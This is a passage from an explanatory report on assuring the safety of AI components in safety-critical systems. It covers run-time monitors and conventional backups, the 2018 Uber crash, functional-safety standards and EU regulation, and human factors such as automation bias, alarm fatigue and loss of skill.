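A simpler backup protects only in conditions where both its monitor and its recovery function work. Suppose a drone's monitor needs a satellite signal and its recovery function can cope with winds up to 40 km/h. In winds above that speed, the drone has no protection, even with a perfect signal. ASTM requires designers to keep the aircraft within the conditions covered, so they still have to detect when those conditions no longer hold, which can be difficult for a learned system.

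Nagarajan and colleagues explain that in run-time assurance, the monitor, switch and recovery function still need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. But engineers can apply their usual methods to this simpler software, and can update the neural network without certifying everything again. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well.

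### What flight tests have shown

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has the strongest record, and it shows that a simple monitor can intervene late, rarely and successfully. But it guards against mistakes by a human pilot, so its record doesn't show how often a backup would have to intervene when a neural network is in control.

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, has tested the method with a neural network that plans how to avoid another aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the design, in which a conventional backup planner produces its own avoidance plan. The run-time software predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses each plan and selects the one the test aircraft will follow. The demonstrations included moving storm cells and a deliberately defective network.

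Cofer gives no success rates, but he shows why the network needed a guard. Collins checked the network with a verifier and found that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. An engineer who had tested only the first situation could easily have trusted the network too much.

Other tests suggest that the method is practical. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flights in which onboard software detected hazards and commanded the aircraft to avoid them. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that has flown for two decades with a neural network in its flight controls. A human safety pilot serves as its recovery function, so its record depends on the pilot's attention. In late 2025, the defence company Shield AI was building a system with several monitors to comply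 with F3269 (Logan, 2025). These examples do not yet amount to a long public record of a conventional backup rescuing aircraft from a neural network's mistakes.

### Hazards that only AI can recognise

The monitors in these aviation examples have an easier task than a car's because they don't need a learned model to find the hazard. The F-16 has a stored map of the ground, and Collins's test aircraft received the other aircraft's position by radio.

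Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish assured guards, which use no AI, from unassured guards, which depend on it. An assured guard can keep a drone inside permitted airspace, because conventional navigation shows where the drone is. A self-driving car's guard can use ordinary physics to check that a planned manoeuvre leaves enough room to brake, but only for objects it has information about. If it gets its list of objects from the same perception software as the AI driver, neither the guard nor the driver can protect a pedestrian missing from that list.

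The radar or laser ranging that Winther and Fredriksen recommend for collision avoidance can detect an object ahead, but can't identify it or predict what it will do next. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the AI driver recognises a cardboard box on the road and prepares to drive over it, while the simple backup detects an unknown obstacle and brakes hard. If engineers give the backup a learned model so that it can recognise boxes, they have to trust that model not to mistake a person for a box.

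A simple guard might work even here. In the last second before a collision, a car can do little except brake or swerve, so the guard may not need to understand how the danger arose. Bloomfield and Rushby take this argument seriously, but engineers would still have to show that the guard always chooses the right response. The guard would also do nothing about hazards that don't lead to a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

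Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, and give autonomous driving as an example. They write that "we are stuck" if engineers can't show that the AI is dependable enough in such cases.

### Systems that cannot stop, and monitors that act too often

A simple backup can make a tank safe by shutting its inlet valve, or a railway safe by setting its signals to stop. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to fly it. The German Aerospace Center's design for an uncrewed cargo aircraft avoids part of this problem by ending the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. That would be unacceptable with passengers on board. A backup for an airliner would have to navigate, avoid other traffic and land, and each added task makes it more complex and harder to verify.

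A cautious monitor can also cancel the benefit of the AI. Suppose the AI saves energy mainly by running the gas tank at 58 bar. A monitor that acts at 55 bar would hand control back to the older controller every time, and the owner would pay for an AI system that hardly ever runs. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that if a monitor rejects any output it classifies as unacceptable, the AI can be no smarter than the monitor. They add that monitoring the state of the plant instead gives the AI more freedom, because the monitor can wait until the last possible moment to intervene. Waiting that long leaves a smaller margin for error.

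If a monitor intervenes 20 times a year and only one intervention is for a real emergency, its operators may widen its limits or switch it off, as F-16 pilots did with early ground warnings. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the backup. The AI may also have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the monitor, which further reduces performance.

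### When two detectors fail together

If a simple guard can't recognise the hazard, engineers may add a second learned detector. Suppose each of two detectors misses one pedestrian in 100, and the car brakes if either detects the person. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as fog. The calculation becomes:

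- shared misses: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- separate misses that happen to coincide: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00008
- total: about 0.0011, or roughly one in 1,000

The pair fails at about 11 times the rate in the first calculation, and shared misses account for more than 90 percent of its failures. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would leave the total failure rate at about one in 1,000. Halving the share of misses with a common cause would nearly halve it.

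Two neural networks can easily share a weakness. If both learned from pictures that include very few people pushing bicycles, both may misjudge a person pushing one. Using a different type of network does not fill this gap in the data. If the same faulty software labelled both sets of pictures, both networks learn its mistakes. Language models from different companies also tend to make the same errors.

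Some scenes are hard for any detector. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving taxi, and doubt that any test set would have included such an event. They add that these difficult cases do not become rarer as developers examine more of them. Using different sensors helps more than using different networks, since radar can detect a person a camera misses in the dark. But heavy spray or a badly mounted bumper could still affect both sensors.

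Bloomfield and Rushby expect a varied set of detectors to be more reliable than a single one, but say there is no feasible way to validate that the detectors fail independently. If two detectors each fail once in 10,000 demands, multiplying their rates gives a joint failure rate of one in 100 million, but testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to confirm it. A joint failure rate below one in 1,000 is a more realistic claim, because about 3,000 representative demands without a joint failure would support it.

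### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo, had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that switched off whenever Uber's automated system was driving.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
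| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software identified an imminent collision and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | The car hit her at about 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay before hard braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. Uber relied on the human operator in such emergencies, but the operator was looking down until about a second before the impact.

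Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching off the factory braking. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Both problems fall under Winther and Fredriksen's third claim, that the new equipment must not make the old protection fail. Uber could not show this for its car, and it switched off the protection instead of fixing the conflict.

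Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is probably a best case, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to deal with pedestrians. But even partial braking could have made the collision much less severe. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy without fully replacing it.

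Uber solved both technical conflicts before it resumed tests on public roads nine months later. It moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command took priority, and left the factory braking on, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It also removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about how often they would occur on the 45 mph road where the crash happened.

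### Depending on the whole system

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to assurance. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to justify confidence in the AI component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Under the dependability perspective, they trust that component as little as possible and rely on the system around it, which has layers of protection ending in a conventional guard. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second but think that cars and many other systems need both, because the guards may need AI to perceive their surroundings.

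This approach is modelled on nuclear power stations, where an operational control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The limitation system makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer.

A self-driving car could have similar layers. In the example of the cardboard box, a second AI system with its own perception software might also see only an unknown obstacle, but early enough to change lanes without triggering the simple emergency brake. Suppose the AI driver alone would trigger that brake once every 1,000 hours, and the second system handles nine in ten of these situations. The brake then acts once every 10,000 hours, which passengers are more likely to tolerate. Testers can check a tenfold improvement fairly easily, but they could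 never check a claim that the two AI systems fail together only once in a billion hours.

This answers the objection that simple backups act too often. It does not help with hazards the emergency brake can't detect, where safety still depends on the two AI systems and how often they fail together. Engineers can sometimes avoid this dependence by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it doesn't need sophisticated AI to recognise other vehicles and pedestrians.

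## What do laws and standards demand before AI may protect people?

A company that sells an AI system to protect people must obey the law wherever it sells the system, and customers usually expect it to follow their industry's safety standards too. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but regulators often judge good practice by them. Engineers wrote most of them for software that follows written rules. As of December 2026, few of these documents forbid AI, but hardly any specify how much evidence is enough for a learned component. The European Union has the most detailed law but has postponed the main requirements to 2027 and 2028.

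### IEC 61508 and its revision

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, deals with AI in one line of a table of software design techniques. That line covers using AI to correct faults. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, interprets it as guidance on AI in general, with AI not recommended above SIL 1 and neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they justify it in the safety plan and the assessor agrees.

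The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle, because it assumes methods that don't suit machine learning. For example, developers have to trace each software requirement back to a safety requirement. If the requirement is to detect every pedestrian, they would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. Coding rules and reviews work for the program that runs a neural network, but not for the millions of numbers inside the network. The IET conclude that developers have to fill this gap with other safety arguments.

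A third edition of IEC 61508 is almost finished. Voting on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC project record. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition sorts AI software into three technology classes. The draft scope of Part 1 covers class I, and class II if developers also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III software, although SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of Part 3, on software, mentions classes II and III, but the sentence is too garbled to tell whether IEC means to include them. The revision therefore gives developers a recognised way to use some AI in safety functions, but they have to get most of the detail from TS 22440.

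### The classes and usage levels of TR 5469

The three classes come from TR 5469, the ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The classes depend on whether engineers have methods to show that the technology is safe:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer chose or checked can qualify.
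- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods, such as additional tests, that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough.

The report also grades how the AI is used, from A1 to D.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network triggers a car's brakes |
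| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model checks a pressure sensor for faults |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that decides automatically | An AI tool writes a tank's shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps develop a function that does not decide automatically | An AI tool helps design an operator's warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI controller changes how often a tank's shutdown has to act |
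| D | Isolated, with no effect on the safety function | An AI system plans deliveries on a separate computer |

Class I technology can be used at every level under existing standards. Class II technology must meet extra requirements at levels A1 to C, and these vary by level. The report offers no acceptable method for class III technology at levels A1 to C, which leaves only level D. This is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning after installation.

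This is stricter than Winther and Fredriksen's advice, which allows any model behind a conventional safety function, even one that keeps learning. An AI controller that pushes a tank towards its pressure limit more often is at level C, because it increases the demands on the shutdown system. Under TR 5469, a class III model would be unacceptable there, however good the shutdown system. The concern is reasonable, since more frequent demands mean more accidents. But a reliable limit on the number of demands would address the same problem and be easier to demonstrate than the model's safety.

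The boundary between classes II and III is a matter of judgement. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German body that represents workplace safety in standardisation, notes that deep learning systems are too complex to describe fully, which makes them hard to evaluate fully. One assessor might decide that extensive testing is enough to put a pedestrian detector in class II, while another might put it in class III.

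TR 5469 is also only a report and contains no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard but can contain requirements. According to the ISO/IEC project description, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that guard AI, and for AI used in design. Part 3, which will give worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). If the new IEC 61508 is published first, it will refer developers of class II software to an unfinished document.

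Changes to railway standards are more cautious. *Railway Applications*, which concerns the European railway software standard EN 50716, describes a planned amendment that would acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas not critical to safety. The amendment would also clarify how the standard treats AI in support tools.

### Road vehicles and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming mistake. But a camera system may miss a pedestrian in fog even when every part works as designed, because the design is not good enough for the conditions.

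ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which engineers call a problem with the safety of the intended functionality. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who treats a lane-keeping system as a self-driving one. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists ISO 21448 as one of the few safety standards with any content on AI, and notes that other standards explicitly forbid AI.

The method divides driving situations into four groups, according to whether they are safe or hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that make the system behave dangerously, such as the reflective strips on a pedestrian that two cars failed to handle in IIHS's tests. That hazard may have been unknown before the tests, but once it was known, a manufacturer could retrain the detector, add a sensor or restrict the system. Engineers repeat the process until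 they can argue that the known hazards are under control and that few unknown ones remain.

The last step is the weakest, because nobody can count unknown hazards directly. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer decides how much remaining risk is acceptable and must justify the choice. Long test drives that turn up no new triggering conditions provide some evidence, but they have the same limits as any other testing for rare failures.

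ISO (2024) added a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which connects both standards to machine learning. It sets out a life cycle in which developers derive requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, specify and check the data, train and test the model, argue that the result is safe, and watch for problems after sale. If cars start to meet a new kind of delivery robot, for instance, the manufacturer should notice and revisit the data. AMLAS follows a similar path but does not cover the period after sale.

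None of these standards is law in itself. A manufacturer needs type approval to sell a car in the European Union, and for automatic emergency braking this includes track tests under United Nations rules. The tests cover the car as a whole and do not examine how its developers trained the model.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation covers products such as factory robots, forklifts and packaging machines, along with safety components sold separately. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. But they must use a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a government, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies when such systems are built into a machine.

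The regulation also sets technical requirements for control systems of this kind:

- The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data about their safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A conventional guard, such as a limit switch that stops a robot arm at the edge of its zone, would meet the first requirement fairly easily. But such a guard does not protect a worker already inside the zone when the model fails to detect them.

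The meaning of "self-evolving" is unclear. In ordinary language, it describes a model that keeps learning in use. Most developers freeze a safety model after training, so on that reading the rule would cover almost nothing on the market. A broader reading includes any safety component whose behaviour came from machine learning, and many manufacturers would then need an outside assessment. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a frozen model is just as hard to inspect, but it fits the wording less well.

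### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Companies that supply such systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from August 2027 for AI in products such as lifts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them.

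Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They include safety components used to run road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. AI safety components in products such as lifts and pressure equipment have until 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the deadlines because standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The delay is understandable, because a company can't easily show that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" without a standard that defines the term. It also lets companies sell stand-alone systems for 16 months longer, and AI in products such as lifts for a year longer, without meeting the requirements.

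If a company lawfully sells one unit of a product model before the deadline, it may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It is fairly clear what counts as a significant change in a machine with fixed software, but less clear for a learned component. A lift company might retrain the AI in its door sensor on new pictures every few months without touching the hardware or the program around it. Retraining can change which people the sensor misses, so there is a good case for treating it as a significant change, but the text leaves this open.

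The AI Act also sets no maximum failure rate, so a company still needs a functional safety standard to supply one. Suppose a forklift's automatic braking has to meet SIL 2. Forklifts meet people far more than once a year, so the hourly limit applies, which at the lenient end of SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the rule of three, testing alone would take

3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000 hours without a failure.

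A thousand forklifts that each work 2,000 hours a year would need 18 months to accumulate 3 million operating hours, and their software would have to stay unchanged throughout. A company could meet every documentation requirement in the AI Act with far fewer hours.

### What counts as a safety component

The AI Act's high-risk duties for products can apply to a component only if it is a safety component. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, a component qualifies if it fulfils "a safety function for that product or AI system" or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A component fulfils a safety function if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety".

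The original AI Act already contained both alternatives but did not explain "safety function". The regulation adds that explanation and specifies that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, performance or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Four systems on a forklift show how this works.

| AI system | Safety component? | Reason |
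|---|---|---|
| Brakes when a camera detects a person | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Adjusts braking to save battery power, and could release the brakes if it fails | Yes | Its failure endangers people |
| Counts pallets | No | Neither its purpose nor its failure concerns safety |
| Beeps when someone is near, and is sold as "driver assistance" | Unclear | The answer depends on its stated purpose and on how its failure affects the driver |

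The warning system is the difficult case, because the company that supplies an AI system determines its intended purpose. A manufacturer could describe the beep as a convenience. If it fails, a driver who keeps looking is no worse off than in a forklift without it. But a regulator could reasonably argue that drivers will come to rely on the beep, so its failure endangers people. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the change as a way to exclude functions that only assist users or optimise performance, if their failure poses no risk. Much will depend on how strictly authorities apply that condition.

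The forklift's automatic braking is a safety component, but it is high-risk only if the product also requires a third-party assessment. That depends on how "self-evolving" behaviour is interpreted. On the broad reading, the braking system needs a notified body and is high-risk. On the narrow reading, a model that no longer learns might avoid both, although separate rules for devices that detect people could still apply. Escaping the strictest rules for that reason would be odd, because people's lives would still depend on the system. Under either reading, the manufacturer would have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements.

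### Machinery moves to its own law

Even if the forklift's braking is high-risk, most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a list of products that sector laws govern. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

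Supporters of the move want to avoid double regulation. Without the move, a robot manufacturer would have to comply with two laws that both require risk assessments, technical files and checks on the same safety function. Any conflict between the laws would cost money without making the robot safer. Inspectors who know machinery may also be better than specialists in AI law at judging whether a robot will stop in time. The European Union requires the level of protection to remain consistent with the AI Act, and manufacturers may use standards written for that Act until equivalent machinery standards exist.

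Trade unions object that the workers who stand next to these machines could lose protection. The objection has some force, because the list of rules that the Commission must carry over covers manufacturers but leaves out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. Those duties require employers to assign competent people to oversee the system and to tell workers about it before using it at work. General workplace safety law would still require employers to train and consult staff, but the specific duties on AI would no longer apply to machinery.

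The machinery amendment also had little time for scrutiny. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that it came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Whether protection stays the same now depends on requirements that the Commission must write. A requirement to record and report serious incidents would matter most, because the reports would show whether the other rules are working.

### Aviation

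The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA distinguishes three levels of AI. Level 1 AI assists a person, for example by highlighting another aircraft on a display. Level 2 AI works with a person as a team and may carry out actions under that person's supervision. Level 3 AI acts with little or no supervision. The proposal covers only levels 1 and 2, and only systems that learn from data.

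This leaves out some of the most useful protections. A system like the F-16's ground-collision avoidance has to act when the pilot is unconscious, so nobody can supervise it. A version with a learned component would probably fall into level 3.

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. For conventional aviation software, engineers check the code against detailed requirements. With learning assurance, they must also show that the data represents the operating domain, that the training process was sound, and that the model works on data not used in training. They then convert the model into software for the aircraft and check it again on the intended hardware. The second check is worthwhile because a network can give different answers on different computers, as the VNN-COMP organisers found.

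The comment period ended in February 2026, and EASA planned to follow this general framework with a second proposal for particular fields of aviation. In July, the 2026 regulation strengthened the legal basis by extending the list of aviation rules for which the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. These requirements apply to aircraft only through aviation law, so EASA's approval process still governs. Until the new rules are final, companies have to agree on the evidence with EASA case by case.

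In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety instead of a rule. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. The existing system can accommodate learned AI but not learning AI, because the agency approves a particular version of a product and learning AI may change after approval. The agency wants to begin with lower-risk uses and extend its methods as experience grows.

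### Nuclear plants and industrial control systems

Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada published joint principles for AI in 2024. Operators start from existing nuclear standards, since the principles did not create a separate approval route, then consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much it can do without a person. The regulators recognise that it is very hard to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, which makes it difficult to give the component credit in a plant's safety analysis. The practical course is to design the plant to stay safe if the AI fails. On this basis, a document search tool like the one at Diablo Canyon is much easier to approve than a neural network that shuts down a reactor.

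In December 2025, US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several allied countries, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI, to keep people responsible for decisions, and to make sure the plant can fall back to a safe state. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. Where possible, they recommend sending data out of the control network for analysis instead of giving an AI system access to the network.

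That last recommendation also helps with functional safety. If data can only flow outwards, a faulty or compromised model cannot send a command to a valve, which brings the system closer to TR 5469's level D. The model could still give an operator bad advice. The guidance is not binding, so its effect depends on whether operators, insurers and national regulators adopt it.

### The rules by sector

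The table shows the position in December 2026. Where a sector has no specific rule for AI, the general safety rules still apply.

| Sector | Binding rule | Evidence demanded | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery, EU | Machinery Regulation | Outside assessment of "self-evolving" safety components; limits on movement; records of safety decisions | 20 January 2027; further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
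| Lifts, pressure equipment and similar products, EU | AI Act and product laws | Risk management, data quality, documentation, oversight, accuracy | 2 August 2028 |
| Road traffic, energy and water supply, EU | AI Act | The same, for AI used as a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
| Cars, EU | Type-approval law | Track tests of braking | In force |
| Cars, US | Federal braking rule | Track tests, including pedestrians in the dark | 1 September 2029; regulator proposes 2031 |
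| Aviation, EU | Aviation safety law | Existing certification; EASA proposes learning assurance | In force; AI rules not final |
| Aviation, US | Aviation safety law | Existing certification, with AI methods agreed case by case | In force |
| Nuclear power, US, UK and Canada | National licensing rules | Proof that the plant is safe, including if the AI fails | In force |
| Industrial control systems, US and allies | General and sector safety laws; the AI guidance is voluntary | Depends on the sector; guidance advises human control and a safe fallback | Guidance from December 2025 |

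## What happens to the people and organisations that rely on AI protection?

People who rely on a protective AI system tend to check its output less, respond slowly if it raises many false alarms, and lose practice at the work it does for them. Some also take more risks because they expect it to protect them. Companies may cut staff, inspections and manual controls once the system seems to work, which makes a later failure more damaging. The system may still reduce risk overall, because people make mistakes without it too. But keeping a human in the loop to approve the AI's decisions is often a much weaker safeguard than it sounds.

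### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before machine learning reached control rooms. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong.

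Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some companies make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

An automatic controller can also hide a fault. If a gas tank springs a small leak, the controller may open the inlet valve a little wider to hold the pressure at 50 bar. The reading looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then the pressure drops quickly. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

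Bainbridge's most serious point is that the operator is given "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without checking. A track inspector might report a defect that isn't there because the software flagged it, or miss a broken fastener that the software didn't flag.

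Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

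| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the simulated AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so the figures don't apply directly to real products. But people might trust an AI more if it made fewer errors.

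Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a larger experiment, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Participants remotely reviewed ten patients each and rated their own concern about every patient from 0 to 10. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the AI was most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100 percent, which presumably means they were more concerned about stable patients than about those in danger.

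In some cases, the AI also marked the data relevant to the patient's condition, but this made little difference, even when the data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which outweighed everything else on the screen.

Other studies have found a weaker effect or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and were paid to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own jobs. Dratsch's radiologists were also experts reading mammograms, so expertise does not always protect people. Still, laboratory studies probably exaggerate the problem for staff who care about the result.

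Better AI may make people less careful. Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that when a system is highly accurate, experts verify less, consider fewer explanations and are less likely to notice its errors. If an AI makes a tenth as many errors but its users catch 10 percent of them instead of 90, almost as many errors get through as before.

### Ignored alarms

Frequent false alarms make people distrust warnings. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87 percent of the monitors' alarms about patients needed no action, as did 99 percent on the ordinary ward. The more of these unnecessary alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. Nurses with more alarms may also have been busier, which could explain part of the delay.

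Slow responses to alarms can come from workload as well as carelessness. If 99 alarms in 100 need no action and each takes two minutes to check, a nurse spends more than three hours checking them for every alarm that needs action. Learned detectors can create the same problem because real hazards are rare.

Control rooms have similar difficulties. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear plant operators, explains that many alarms, especially false ones, make critical alarms harder to recognise. Operators facing that many alarms also vary more in how they carry out a task, so their response is harder to predict.

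Some people silence the alarm, as F-16 pilots did with early ground warnings. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, its chief electronics technician testified that managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because they did not want false alarms to wake the crew at night.

### Riskier behaviour

Risk compensation means taking more risk because of a protection. The best-known field study involved anti-lock brakes, which use no AI. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) followed a Munich taxi company that had fitted the brakes to part of its fleet. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer than their share of 747 accidents. Hidden sensors in 20 of the taxis recorded very hard braking more often in those with anti-lock brakes, which suggests their drivers used the extra braking power to drive more aggressively.

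Newer driver assistance may have a similar effect. In 2021, IIHS reported that 40 drivers near Boston were 24 percent more likely to exceed the speed limit when they used adaptive cruise control or a system that also steered. This is weaker evidence of risk compensation, because the drivers may have set a high speed and left it there.

People can adapt only to a protection they notice. A taxi driver feels anti-lock brakes working on every slippery road, but many drivers never have their automatic emergency braking activate. PARTS measured the benefit of automatic braking on public roads, so its estimate already reflects most of any extra risk that drivers took.

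Workers are more likely to change their behaviour when they see a protection working every day. In the earlier example of a factory robot, the learned model missed a worker about once every 500 shifts. If workers start taking a short cut past the robot because they have always seen it stop, and enter its zone three times as often, the model will miss one about every 167 shifts, so the risk triples even though the software is no worse.

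### Loss of skill

Bainbridge explains that operators lose the ability to take over because their skills gradually decline without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while one who is inexperienced or out of practice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. A takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation.

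The first operators of an automated plant often learned to run it by hand. Bainbridge warned that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera) provides some of the first evidence that people can lose skill when they work with a machine-learning system. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after doctors there began using AI to find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

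That is a relative drop of about a fifth within months among 19 experienced doctors. The study was not randomised, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop. The doctors may also have become less attentive rather than less able, in which case they might recover quickly once they stopped using the AI.

### Thirty seconds in a control room

Many companies and regulators treat human approval as the answer to these problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The overseer has to understand when action is needed and be able to take it. Someone who is responsible but can't do both provides only an illusion of control.

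Suppose a gas tank that may burst above 70 bar has reached 52 bar, and the pressure is rising by half a bar a second. An AI assistant concludes that the sensor is faulty and recommends keeping the plant running. The operator has 30 seconds to accept or reject this advice.

The pressure rises by 15 bar in 30 seconds, to 67 bar. If the controls take another ten seconds to stop the rise, it reaches 72 bar, so an operator who takes the full 30 seconds to make the right decision is still too late.

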